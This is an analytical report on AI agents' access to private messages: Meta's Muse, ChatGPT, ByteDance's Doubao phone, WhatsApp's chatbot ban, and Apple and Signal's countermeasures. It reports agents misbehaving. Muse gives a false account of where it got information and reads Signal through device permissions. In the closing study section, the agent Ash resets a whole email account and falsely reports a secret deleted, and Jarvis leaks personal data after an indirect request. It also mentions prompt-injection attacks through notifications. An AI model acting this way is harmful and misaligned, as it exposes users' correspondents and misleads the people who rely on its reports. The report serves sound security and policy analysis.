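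Having no access is the only option in the table that protects every correspondent. Leaving the plugin uninstalled isn't enough to prevent access, because the Computer Use recipe shows that ChatGPT can also read a thread by operating Messages on the screen. Preventing access requires the user to refuse Full Disk Access and keep Computer Use away from Messages.

A user with no plugin can still text an agent. In late October OpenAI began letting some US subscribers exchange texts with their "dot", an always-on agent in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this gives neither the dot nor the company access to the user's other text conversations.

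### ChatGPT on Android

In late November, reports based on code in ChatGPT's Android app suggested that OpenAI was preparing to give ChatGPT access to text messages and the screen. Unused code can show that developers are working on a feature, but they may change or abandon it before release.

OpenAI's release notes from 14 August to 30 October don't announce either kind of access on Android, and neither do the entries for 12 to 16 November in *Note de lansare* (2026), a Romanian-language edition of the notes. These entries are older than the reports, so they can't rule out a later release.

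Access to texts could be narrower on Android than on a Mac. Android has a separate permission for text messages, which OpenClaw's app already uses, so ChatGPT could read SMS without access to the user's mail and backups. Screen access would be broader, since the agent could see WhatsApp or Signal conversations whenever they were open.

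## Meta's Muse on Mac, Android and iPhone

While OpenAI was reportedly still working on access to texts in ChatGPT's Android app, Meta's agent Muse could already read some messages on Android phones through notifications. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and by mid-November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times. It runs on Macs, Android phones and iPhones, which differ a good deal in how much they let an app access. In November, Reuters reported that in tests Muse could read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on an Android phone and a Mac but not on an iPhone.

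### Connected apps and device permissions

Muse is one of several consumer agents that answer email, book appointments and shop online, sometimes without a direct instruction. Meta runs each user's agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, according to the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). Meta tells users they have full control over which apps they connect. It also warns that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

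The virtual machine is meant to keep one person's agent away from another person's data. It does little to limit what the agent reads from its own user's phone or laptop. Muse's access to those devices depends on an installed app and the permissions the user grants it.

Connecting an app to Muse and granting Muse a permission are separate steps. A user connects Messages, for example, through Meta's "Connector" tool, and Muse's settings then show it as enabled. A permission such as accessibility access isn't tied to one app and may let Muse read several. Someone who checks only the connected apps can therefore miss much of what Muse can see.

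### The dispute over Jason Aten's messages

In late September Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read and uploaded the conversations in Apple's Messages app on Aten's Mac without permission. Aten reported explicitly declining to connect Messages and later finding it enabled in Muse's settings. Heer (2026) sets out the claims on both sides in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*.

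Andy Stone, a vice-president of communications at Meta, answered that Muse can't read Messages unless both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages Connector in Muse are on. In a second column, Aten seemed to suggest that Full Disk Access had been on for a time and that Muse could still read messages after it was turned off. Heer points out that this could indicate a security problem in macOS, but finds Aten's description too confusing to be sure what happened.

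Two software developers tested the part of the dispute that outsiders can check. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to Micro.blog, Reece's own Mac app, that tried to open the Messages database. Like Muse, Micro.blog runs outside the sandbox that confines many Mac apps, but macOS still blocked it. Reece then tried having the app use Terminal, Apple's command-line program, to read the database. This works only if Terminal has Full Disk Access, and macOS first asked the user to confirm that one app could control the other. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a request.

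*Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer who recorded what happens when someone first opens Muse on a virtual Mac. Muse can open the System Settings page that controls Full Disk Access, but macOS gives apps no way to request the permission or switch it on, so the user has to switch it on by hand. Johnson concludes that if Muse did upload the messages, Aten must have granted the access at some point.

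That conclusion is very probably right, because the barrier held in both of Reece's attempts and Muse's ordinary set-up offers no way around it. However, the tests can't rule out an unknown flaw in macOS, and neither developer examined Aten's Mac.

The tests don't settle Aten's more specific complaint, that the Messages Connector was on after Aten had declined it. Anyone with a Mac can test the Full Disk Access setting, because macOS enforces it. The Connector is part of Meta's own software, and outsiders have little way to find out who or what switched it on.

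Tsai, who also develops Mac software, thinks that Muse asked for Full Disk Access and that Aten either forgot granting it or didn't understand what it allowed. If Muse could still read messages later, it may have been using copies it had uploaded earlier. Turning off the permission would stop Muse from reading the database again, but it wouldn't delete anything already uploaded. Nobody has confirmed this explanation.

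Muse also gave a false account of its source, at first explaining that it had read Aten's notifications. Reece considers this a clear hallucination. The invented explanation supports neither Aten's case nor Meta's, since Muse could have made it up whether or not Aten had given permission. But it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of where it got information. A record kept by the operating system would be better evidence. Tsai lists the lack of such a record among the faults of Full Disk Access, because users can't see what an app did with the permission.

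Reece believes Meta's central claim that Muse does not read the Messages database without permission, but doubts that technical evidence will reassure many people, given Meta's history of privacy violations.

### Apple's announcement and the new Mac permissions

On 2 October, a few days after Aten's first column, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, reprints the announcement from Apple's developer news page. Apple wrote that the permission largely sidesteps its privacy controls so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. It added that communication apps with this access can compromise the privacy of the people their users write to.

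Apple promised that users would be able to grant the access only through "very explicit user action", and warned that the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. At the time, it gave no date and no details of the controls (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). The announcement didn't name Muse, but Gruber and Heer took it as a response to the Aten story.

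Gruber suggests that iPhones have taught people to agree to requests too easily. An iPhone owner can say yes to everything Muse asks for without exposing any email or iMessages, because iOS has no permission that would let an app read them. On a Mac, saying yes to everything gives Muse access to nearly the whole disk. There are around 150 million Mac users, and Gruber thinks most of them don't know about this difference.

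A sterner warning would help some of these people, but Tsai thought its effect would be limited. People install Muse because it can do more than Apple's Siri, and many want it to search their mail or messages. At the time, they could only allow this by sharing everything, so a sterner warning would have discouraged them without giving them a safer option.

Apple's first new controls arrived in mid-November in macOS 27.3 beta 2, a test version, and they include a narrower option. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes the new dialogs. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which opens only the folders the user picks. To give the app everything, the user has to:

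1. click "Bypass System Protections" instead of the default
2. click a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could then reach
3. click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which stays greyed out until the user has clicked every "OK"
4. enter a password and click "Modify Settings".

Before this, the app was usually on the list already and the user only had to click a switch.

For an agent, the choice of folders probably matters more than the extra clicks. A user could let Muse sort a folder of invoices without also giving it access to their mail and message archives. Choosing folders may also help people who use ChatGPT's Messages plugin, which has needed Full Disk Access.

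But apps still can't tell macOS which folders they need, or find out which ones the user chose. They have to put the request in their own instructions, so the user depends on the agent's maker to say how much access is enough. Apple advises anyone who is unsure to contact the app's developer. Tsai would also like a read-only option, because an app that only needs to read a folder can currently change or delete its contents.

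Apple also split the permission that lets one app control others into separate settings called "Accessibility" and "System & App Protection Override" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). Users can make an app ask each time it needs access, and an indicator appears in the menu bar when an app uses the override to control another. Some early testers complained that they couldn't hide the indicator, even for tools they trusted, such as apps that arrange windows. If harmless tools trigger the indicator all day, people may stop noticing it when an agent does.

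The changes apply only to new requests, so anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September still has it on unless they have turned it off.

### How Muse read Signal messages

For the investigation published on 18 November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. Muse reminded one employee, who was using it on a personal phone, to answer a sister's message on Signal. The employee did not remember giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

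Other posts are harder to interpret. During one employee's regular chats about fishing weather and tides, Muse added the balances of two accounts, at Capital One and Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reports that a member of Meta's AI team explained that Meta had given Muse built-in prompts to start conversations between sessions, and these seemed to lead it to make things up, often about money or security.

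Ma writes that the out-of-context messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or real. If Muse invented them, they are not evidence of what it could access, since an agent can make up a balance without a bank connection. If they were real, one customer's data had reached another, which would be a failure of Meta's virtual machines rather than of phone permissions.

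The Signal reminder is better evidence of what Muse can reach, because Reuters was able to reproduce the access. It described the employee's experience to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Together they asked Muse to read Signal messages on devices with different operating systems:

- On an Android phone, Muse used its access to notifications and retrieved the text of the messages.
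- On an Apple laptop, it read them using accessibility access and screenshots.
- On an iPhone, the system blocked the same requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

On the Android phone and the laptop, Muse bypassed the Connector tool and used permissions it had received during set-up, so leaving Signal off the list of connected apps did not keep Muse out of Signal. To keep it out, the user would have had to know that a notification or accessibility permission also gave access to Signal, and refuse it.

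Muse didn't break Signal's encryption on either device. Like ChatGPT's plugin, it read the messages after the app had decrypted them.

### What notifications give away

An Android app with notification access can read other apps' notifications. Notifications from a chat app often show the sender's name and the start of the message. OpenClaw's Android app can also reply to notifications, but the Reuters tests covered only reading.

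Notification access gives an agent much less of a conversation than Full Disk Access does, because it covers messages as they arrive, not the years of history in a database, and long messages may be cut off. But it covers many more apps. Suppose someone connects only a calendar to Muse, on a phone that also has Signal, WhatsApp, and banking, email and pharmacy apps. The Connector list shows one source, but if notification access is on and the other five apps display text in their notifications, Muse can read from six. An agent that saves what it reads could build a sizeable archive over a few months, though Reuters did not report that Muse does this.

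This access is more worrying in an agent that starts conversations by itself. ChatGPT's plugin reads messages only on request, so the user has at least some idea of what it is reading. But the Meta employee who got the reminder about Signal hadn't asked Muse for anything.

Notifications can also carry text from strangers to the agent. SafeBreach attacked Gemini through WhatsApp and Slack notifications, and anyone who can message a Muse user could try something similar. The Reuters tests did not address whether Muse would follow instructions sent this way.

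A user can close this route by turning off Muse's notification access in Android's settings. Signal can also hide message text in its notifications, which protects it from every app with notification access, but the user then has to open Signal to read messages. Without notification access, Muse can't remind people to reply to messages. Some users would miss these reminders, which are reasonable for an assistant to offer if the user has agreed to them.

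### What Meta and Signal said

Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". Its spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta told Ma that notification access is an Android option that users must opt in to and isn't specific to Muse. It also said that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

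This is hard to reconcile with the employee's finding that Muse had notification access by default. Meta says its staff use versions of Muse with some functions the public doesn't have, so the two accounts may describe different software. The employees may also have agreed to the access during set-up without realising what it covered, much as Tsai supposes Aten did. In that case Meta would be right that they opted in, but the opt-in would have given them little protection.

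Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called releasing agents with such deep access to people's devices "technologically reckless" (Uniting Now, 2026, *META'S NEW AI ASSISTANT UNEXPECTEDLY ACCESSED PRIVATE SIGNAL CHATS*). She also described accessibility features as a "skeleton key" for AI agents.

Two days after the Reuters report, Signal announced that it would restrict screenshots on iPhones running iOS 27, and on Android phones when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. The restriction is on by default, but users can turn it off. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems*, reports that the restriction is aimed at Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence, which are built into phones.

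Signal's update would not have stopped Muse in either of the tests where Muse succeeded. On Android, Muse read notifications and did not need screenshots. On the Mac it did use screenshots, but the new restriction covers only phones, and Signal says it lacks robust tools against agents on macOS in particular, according to SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026). Whittaker acknowledged that the remedy is "incomplete". One reason, according to Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents* (2026), is that agents may still reach content stored in files on the device. Someone who uses both Signal and Muse on Android would get more protection from turning off Muse's notification access than from Signal's update.

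### One agent on three operating systems

The Reuters tests are close to a controlled comparison because the testers gave one company's agent nearly the same request on three operating systems.

| Device | How Muse reached Signal messages | What else the same access can reveal | How a user can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Notification access | Notifications from other apps | Refuse notification access, or hide message text in Signal's notifications |
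| Mac | Accessibility access and screenshots | Whatever other apps display | Refuse accessibility access and screen recording |
| iPhone | It did not | – | No action needed in the tested set-up |

The operating system probably caused most of the difference. Six weeks before the blocked request on an iPhone, Gruber had explained why an app like Muse couldn't read a user's encrypted messages there, however many requests the user approved. Gruber's examples were iMessage and WhatsApp, and the same explanation fits the Signal result. Without that explanation, a single blocked request would be weak evidence, because Muse for iPhone is a separate program from Muse for Android and Meta might not have built the feature for it.

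The tests are better read as a measure of how much each system allows its owner to give away, because they can't show how exposed a typical user is. The result on Android and the Mac depended on permissions that someone had granted during set-up, and a tester who had refused notification access on Android would presumably have got the same result as on the iPhone. The tests also don't show how often Muse reads messages unprompted, because the testers asked it to read them. Evidence for that comes from the employees' posts, and some of those employees may have been using versions that the public doesn't have.

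The testers were not neutral either. Signal competes with WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and Signal's president is a prominent critic of agents like Muse. More tests by other people would therefore be useful, although Meta responded by discussing consent and did not deny that the access was possible.

The Mac result may already be out of date for new users. Apple said an update had restricted the accessibility route, probably the one in the macOS 27.3 beta. That update doesn't revoke permissions users have already granted, so people who set up Muse before it may still be exposed.

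iPhone owners pay for their protection with convenience. Muse can't summarise the Signal messages they missed or remind them to reply, even if they would like it to. Gruber notes that the European Union wants to make Apple allow this kind of access under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. If it succeeds, iPhone owners will be able to let an agent read their messages, and their privacy will depend, as it already does on a Mac, on whether they understand what they are agreeing to.

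## Apps and messaging platforms that refuse agents

An app's developer can refuse an agent even if the phone's owner and manufacturer have both allowed it. In December 2025, WeChat, Alipay and several Chinese banking apps blocked a phone whose built-in assistant could see their screens and press their buttons. In January 2026, WhatsApp banned every general-purpose AI assistant except Meta's own, although the banned assistants could read only the messages people sent them. European regulators ordered Meta to let them back in.

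### The Doubao phone's access to other apps

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, announced a phone assistant based on its Doubao model on 1 December 2025, along with a partnership with the phone maker ZTE, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). ZTE's Nubia M153 came with the assistant built in. China Daily (2025) describes the phone as an engineering prototype whose owners could order takeaway food, compare prices or reply to WeChat messages by voice.

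The Doubao assistant used INJECT_EVENTS rather than accessibility access. This Android permission lets software insert taps, swipes and key presses as if a finger had made them. Android reserves it for software that carries the phone maker's digital signature. Sun (2025) explains that the phone maker signed the assistant with its private system key, which made the assistant part of the operating system.

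The Doubao phone's assistant could also read the screen, so it didn't need an app's cooperation. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) contrasts this with Samsung's Galaxy S26, which mainly uses interfaces that 200 leading apps have opened to it. Those interfaces let each app's developer decide which functions the agent can use. On the Doubao phone, developers had no say unless they blocked the assistant. The operating system is normally one of the stronger barriers between an agent and an app, but here it supported the agent.

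ByteDance has stated that the assistant uses the permission only with the user's explicit consent.

### Bank balances on other devices

One user found a bank balance displayed in Doubao, on the phone and on other devices logged in to the same account. A video of this spread widely in China before it was taken down. Sacks reports that other users then tried the same thing and found card balances, unpaid bills, digital-currency wallets and investment accounts.

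The videos suggest that information from a banking app had left the phone, though they don't show a leak to a stranger, since the users were looking at their own accounts on their own devices. An industry expert told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that for tasks involving planning, the phone uploads a screenshot at each step. The expert said ByteDance's servers process these screenshots without storing them or using them to train models.

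The expert and the users could both be right. The servers might delete the screenshot while the assistant's written answer, including the balance, stays in a chat history shared between the user's devices. This is only a guess, but it shows why a promise not to store screenshots may not cover all the information the agent took from them.

### How the apps responded

Within days, WeChat began logging out users of the Doubao phone. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, by Lv, Li and Zheng, reports that the logouts happened when the assistant tried to run WeChat, and that users saw a message about an abnormal login environment. Alipay and the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank also blocked the assistant. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) lists four more apps owned by Alibaba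 that reportedly refused logins from the phone, including the shopping app Taobao.

The banks mainly worried that they couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's. If a criminal took control of the agent, a fraudulent transfer would look like an ordinary one. A bank therefore can't block only the agent's payments, but its app can refuse to run on phones known to have such an agent.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). WeChat said the phone had triggered its existing security controls. This is plausible because criminals also use software that imitates a person's taps. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) likewise attributes the warnings and logouts to the assistant's imitation of human use.

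Whatever the reason, WeChat's refusal put far more pressure on ByteDance than any one user could, because few people in China would buy a phone that couldn't run WeChat. They use it to talk to nearly everyone they know, to pay and to make bookings.

### ByteDance's restrictions and the regulators

ByteDance had planned to require manual confirmation of sensitive steps such as final payments, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant*. China Daily reports that by 10 December ByteDance had gone further by placing more limits on the assistant in banking, payment and other financial apps, stopping it from automatically collecting points and rewards in various apps, and suspending it in some competitive games.

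These changes addressed unfair play and the risk to users' money. The main changes China Daily describes don't cover messaging, so WeChat's own refusal was probably still the main obstacle to an agent reading people's chats.

Chinese media reported in December that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives over security and competition, but according to TechNode, a source familiar with the matter told reporters this was untrue. Sacks visited Beijing shortly after the launch and heard from people in the industry that regulators were watching how the phone worked in practice before deciding what to do. Sacks wrote in March 2026 that no rule prevented other manufacturers from giving an agent the same permission, and that ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo and Vivo.

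By then, several proposals were circulating:

- Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, wants standards under which the agent would detect a risky action, such as a transfer, and hand control back to the user.
- Others want phones to process chat logs and photo albums on the device and not in the cloud.
- A third group would treat agents as gatekeepers under competition law, so that Doubao could not steer shoppers to ByteDance's own shop on Douyin, its Chinese video app.

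A financial technology industry alliance had also published recommendations for agents in finance. Like other confirmation steps, Chen's proposal works only if the agent first recognises that an action is risky. Processing chats on the device would keep them off ByteDance's servers but wouldn't stop an agent from sending them to someone else.

A rule covering only the Doubao permission would also miss phones whose agents use accessibility access. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, tested six such smartphones and found, according to Sacks's summary, that the agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the access off after each task, while others turned it on to order a taxi and left it on.

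### WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose assistants

WhatsApp excluded assistants through a contract. Companies such as airlines, shops and restaurants use its Business API, a programming interface, to connect their own systems to WhatsApp and exchange messages with customers. Some AI companies used it too. A user could add ChatGPT as a contact and send it questions, which OpenAI's servers answered. ChatGPT didn't get access to the user's other conversations.

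On 15 October 2025, Meta banned AI providers from using the WhatsApp interface if AI was the main service they offered. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. The terms let Meta alone decide who counted as an AI provider and what counted as the main service.

WhatsApp was a large part of some companies' business. The decision by Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), describes two smaller assistants, Poke and Luzia. Poke works inside messaging apps and connects to a user's email, calendar and files. Luzia started on WhatsApp and Telegram, and its monthly users fell by 50% to 60% when the Spanish company that makes it tried to move WhatsApp users to a separate app in 2024. OpenAI told the authority that ChatGPT had gained tens of millions of users on WhatsApp worldwide, and that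 few switched to its app even when prompted.

Meta justified the ban by saying that it had built the interface to help businesses serve customers and that general-purpose chatbots "placed a lot of burden" on its systems, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. Meta told the Italian authority that the chatbots caused disruptions even at low levels of use and undermined the business model behind the interface. It also argued that the ban did little harm, because people can easily download another chatbot and fewer than ten of about 600,000 European business accounts were affected.

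AGCM rejected the technical argument. Meta had produced no real evidence that WhatsApp couldn't carry the chatbots. Their messages made up less than 1% of the roughly 150 billion sent on WhatsApp each day, and WhatsApp continued to carry Meta AI, Meta's own assistant. OpenAI had offered, without success, to help pay for the resources it used.

The small number of banned accounts was also a weak defence. A ban on fewer than ten accounts can remove nearly all the competition if those accounts belong to the competitors. The small number also makes the claim of a heavy burden less plausible, although a few accounts can generate a lot of traffic.

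None of Meta's reasons for the ban concerned the privacy of people's chats, and the ban did little to protect it, since a user who told ChatGPT about an illness on WhatsApp could do the same in ChatGPT's own app. The ban did remove a channel through which strangers might have reached an assistant like Poke, but Meta didn't give that as a reason.

### The Italian and European orders

On 24 December 2025, AGCM announced that it had ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy (*A576*, 2025). The European Commission had opened its own investigation that month for the rest of the European Economic Area.

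On 4 March 2026, Meta let rival assistants return for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, considered the fee too high for competitors to sustain (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

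Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that it would give OpenAI and other very large companies a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). But AGCM found that exchanges between users and chatbots had fallen into a paid category of message until Meta itself made that category free in November 2024.

Italy closed its case in June because the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). Meta appealed against the Commission's order at the General Court of the European Union in August, as its law firm Slaughter and May confirms. The appeal doesn't by itself suspend the order. The Commission has since published its full decision, in which it also rejects Meta's technical argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI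 assistants published by EU Commission*. The measures are interim and based on a first assessment, and the Commission still has to decide whether Meta broke the law.

The legal argument depends on what the Business API was for. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies an earlier judgment about Android Auto, Google's software for cars. That judgment held that a dominant company may break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for other companies to use. Meta built the Business API for outside businesses and opened it to them, but it never built WhatsApp's private chat screen for outside software. The same reasoning therefore wouldn't obviously force WhatsApp to admit an agent that reads a user's conversations.

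### Signal's demand for an opt-out

Signal wants app developers to be able to keep agents out of their apps. Its president, Whittaker, has called on operating system makers to give developers settings that let people allow or refuse AI access to an app's data, according to CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*. On 28 October 2026, Whittaker warned that independent developers might otherwise become unable to offer any privacy.

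People who message a friend have no say over an agent on the friend's phone, and the friend may not have knowingly given it access. In July 2025, Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default, and according to CircleID, many users learned of it only from an email.

Developers already have some ways to keep agents out, but each leaves a gap.

| Method | Example | What it leaves open |
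|---|---|---|
| Detect automated use and log the user out | WeChat on the Doubao phone | Agents whose taps look human enough; it may also lock out the phone's owner |
| Ban agents from the official interface | WhatsApp | Agents that read the screen on the user's own device |
| Block screenshots | Signal | Notifications, text read through accessibility access, stored files |
| Offer only chosen functions | Samsung's main method | Agents that can also operate the screen |

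Signal used the third method when it restricted screenshots on phones in November. On Android, an app can mark a window as secure, and the operating system then leaves that window out of screenshots and recordings. This works only if the operating system enforces the mark. If an assistant is part of the operating system, as on the Doubao phone, the manufacturer could in principle exempt it from the restriction.

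Screenshot blocking also hinders people who don't use agents, who may want to save an address from a chat or keep evidence of harassment. But turning the restriction off for these reasons exposes the other people in the conversation.

An opt-out in the operating system could close more of these gaps, because one setting could cover screenshots, accessibility text and notifications. It would still need an exception for screen readers, or blind people who rely on them couldn't use Signal. A list of verified accessibility tools, like the one in Android 17, could allow screen readers without also admitting agents.

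But any developer could use the same setting. A shopping app, for example, could stop an agent from comparing its prices with a competitor's, even if the user had asked for the comparison.

### Security as a way to shut out rivals

Platform owners can use privacy and security to justify keeping rivals out while their own assistants retain access. Heer raises this concern about Apple's plan to tighten Full Disk Access, and expects Apple to exempt Siri from the requests that other companies' agents must make. On the current version of macOS, Siri and Apple Intelligence can use an app unless the user excludes it, while an outside agent has no access by default and must request it.

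Heer thinks Apple has already harmed users by not allowing rivals to replace Siri, which has been able to send texts and emails since the iPhone 4S. Heer doubts Siri would have stayed so poor for a decade if it had faced competition. Strict limits could therefore deprive users of a better assistant, and perhaps a safer one.

Critics in China made a similar argument about the apps that blocked Doubao. Apps earn money from users' attention and data, and an agent that shops across several apps takes some of both. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had taken some of other companies' business and could go on to take all of it. Alipay was blocking Doubao while promoting its own "AI Life Manager", Zhixiabao, which lets agents use services inside Alipay.

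The reply is that a platform's own assistant doesn't give another company access to users' data. An iPhone user already relies on Apple to protect what is on the phone. If that user gives Meta's agent the same access, two companies can lose or misuse the data. Heer accepts part of this, noting that Apple trusts itself and that its users have agreed to its privacy policy. Heer also doubts that protecting Siri is Apple's real reason for the change.

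This reply is reasonable about who holds the data, but it doesn't cover prompt injection. The calendar-invitation attacks worked on Gemini, Google's own assistant, running on Google's own operating system. An attacker can misuse a built-in assistant as easily as an outside one, and may do more damage if the built-in one has wider access.

The reply is also weaker if the platform protects the same data poorly elsewhere. Apple cited correspondents' privacy when it announced its limits. But Heer points out that iCloud device backups include a user's Messages history in a form Apple can decrypt, unless the user turns on Advanced Data Protection, a setting that correspondents can't control.

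### Evidence of protection or self-interest

The most useful evidence is whether a platform applies the same rule to its own assistant. The dialogs can differ, but if reading private messages is dangerous enough to require a warning and a separate choice for outside agents, the platform's own assistant should require them too. Other useful evidence is whether the restriction addresses a specific danger and whether it leaves a safer way to do the same task.

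| Restriction | The platform's own assistant | Danger it addresses | Safer way left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's ban | Meta AI stayed | System load, which Meta didn't prove | None at first; later, paid access |
| Alipay's block on Doubao | Zhixiabao works inside Alipay | An agent moving money as if it were the customer | Functions that Alipay chooses to offer agents |
| Apple's limits on Full Disk Access | Siri has access unless the user excludes an app | Apps reading mail, messages and files | Access to chosen folders |
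| Signal's screenshot restriction | Signal has none | Agents reading private chats | Users can turn the restriction off |

On this evidence, WhatsApp's ban looks the most self-interested. Third-party assistants were on WhatsApp before Meta added its own in March 2025, and seven months later Meta banned the others. Signal's refusal looks the least self-interested because Signal has no assistant to favour, although it competes with WhatsApp for users who care about privacy.

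The other two restrictions are harder to judge. Alipay had a commercial reason to block Doubao, but the risk to customers' money was real, and ByteDance itself limited the assistant in financial apps a few days later. Security would be the more convincing explanation if Alipay opened the services in Zhixiabao to ByteDance's agent on the same terms as its own, whereas offering them only to its own assistant would make the block look more like an attempt to keep customers.

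The test for Apple would be whether Siri asks Mac users for permission before reading each app's data, as outside agents must. This would make Siri slightly less convenient to set up, but Apple wouldn't have to give any other company more access. Heer would prefer lawmakers to set such rules, because a platform that writes them can exempt its own assistant.

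## Agents with their own chat and email accounts

The assistants that Meta banned from WhatsApp had their own accounts there, separate from their users' conversations. People who run personal agents can do the same by giving the agent its own email address or chat account. This protects the owner's friends and colleagues, because the new account doesn't contain their old messages. But anyone who learns the agent's address can write to it, and the agent can write to people its owner has never met.

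OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends separate accounts for most set-ups. Separate accounts limit the damage if something goes wrong, and they let the owner cut off the agent without losing a personal account. They can also make it clearer who is writing, and a message that openly comes from an agent is easier to ignore than one that seems to come from a friend. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a message whose sender introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude. According to the message, the agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity.

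An honest introduction doesn't make the message welcome, though. On 25 December 2025, the agents in AI Village, a public experiment with open-ended goals, had the goal of performing "random acts of kindness". One agent, which nobody had attacked or tricked, sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious, and Gizmodo reports that one of the organisers acknowledged "a strong negative experience".

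### Six agents and twenty testers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested in early 2026 what happens when many people can write to an agent. They connected six OpenClaw agents to Discord, a group-chat service, and had them set up email accounts with human help. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal computer. Inside that machine, it had unrestricted shell access and no limits on its tools, and it could rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled its set-up, but other people could also talk to it.

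The researchers were looking for failures rather than measuring how often they occur, so their eleven main case studies don't show how likely each failure is. Persistence helped the attackers, several of whom failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

### A whole email account reset to delete one message

One failure occurred when a researcher tested how an agent called Ash would handle a secret. The researcher gave Ash a made-up password, which Ash agreed to keep confidential. Ash then revealed on a public Discord channel that a secret existed, but not what it was.

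The researcher asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher agreed and confirmed the choice when Ash asked again. The reset destroyed Ash's connection to its email, which Ash's owner had to set up again by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

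Removing Ash's email account would have prevented this, since there would have been no account to reset. But giving Ash a tool to delete single messages would probably have prevented it too. Ash lacked that tool but had a shell, which let it improvise something much more destructive.

### A refused number and a forwarded email

Another agent, Jarvis, managed email for a fictional owner called Danny. The researchers had planted messages containing Danny's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused when someone other than Danny asked directly for the Social Security number.

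The same person had more success with an indirect request. The attacker claimed to be working on an urgent project that involved Danny, and asked for a list of recent emails and then for their text. Jarvis supplied the messages unredacted, including the number it had refused to give. When the attacker asked it to check for anything missing, the list grew from 6 emails to 18. The same researcher used a similar approach on Ash and got a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine.

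Removing Jarvis's Discord account would have prevented this theft, because the attacker used Discord both to make the request and to receive the answer. It would only have reduced the wider risk to Danny's mailbox, because an incoming email could still have contained a prompt injection, and Jarvis could still have sent data out by email or through its shell.

Fooling Jarvis took no technical skill. An early security guide from OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot (2026), describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

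### An impostor with the owner's name

Every Discord user has a permanent ID and a display name they can change at any time. One attacker changed theirs to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the attacker and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the ID was still the attacker's and refused to cooperate.

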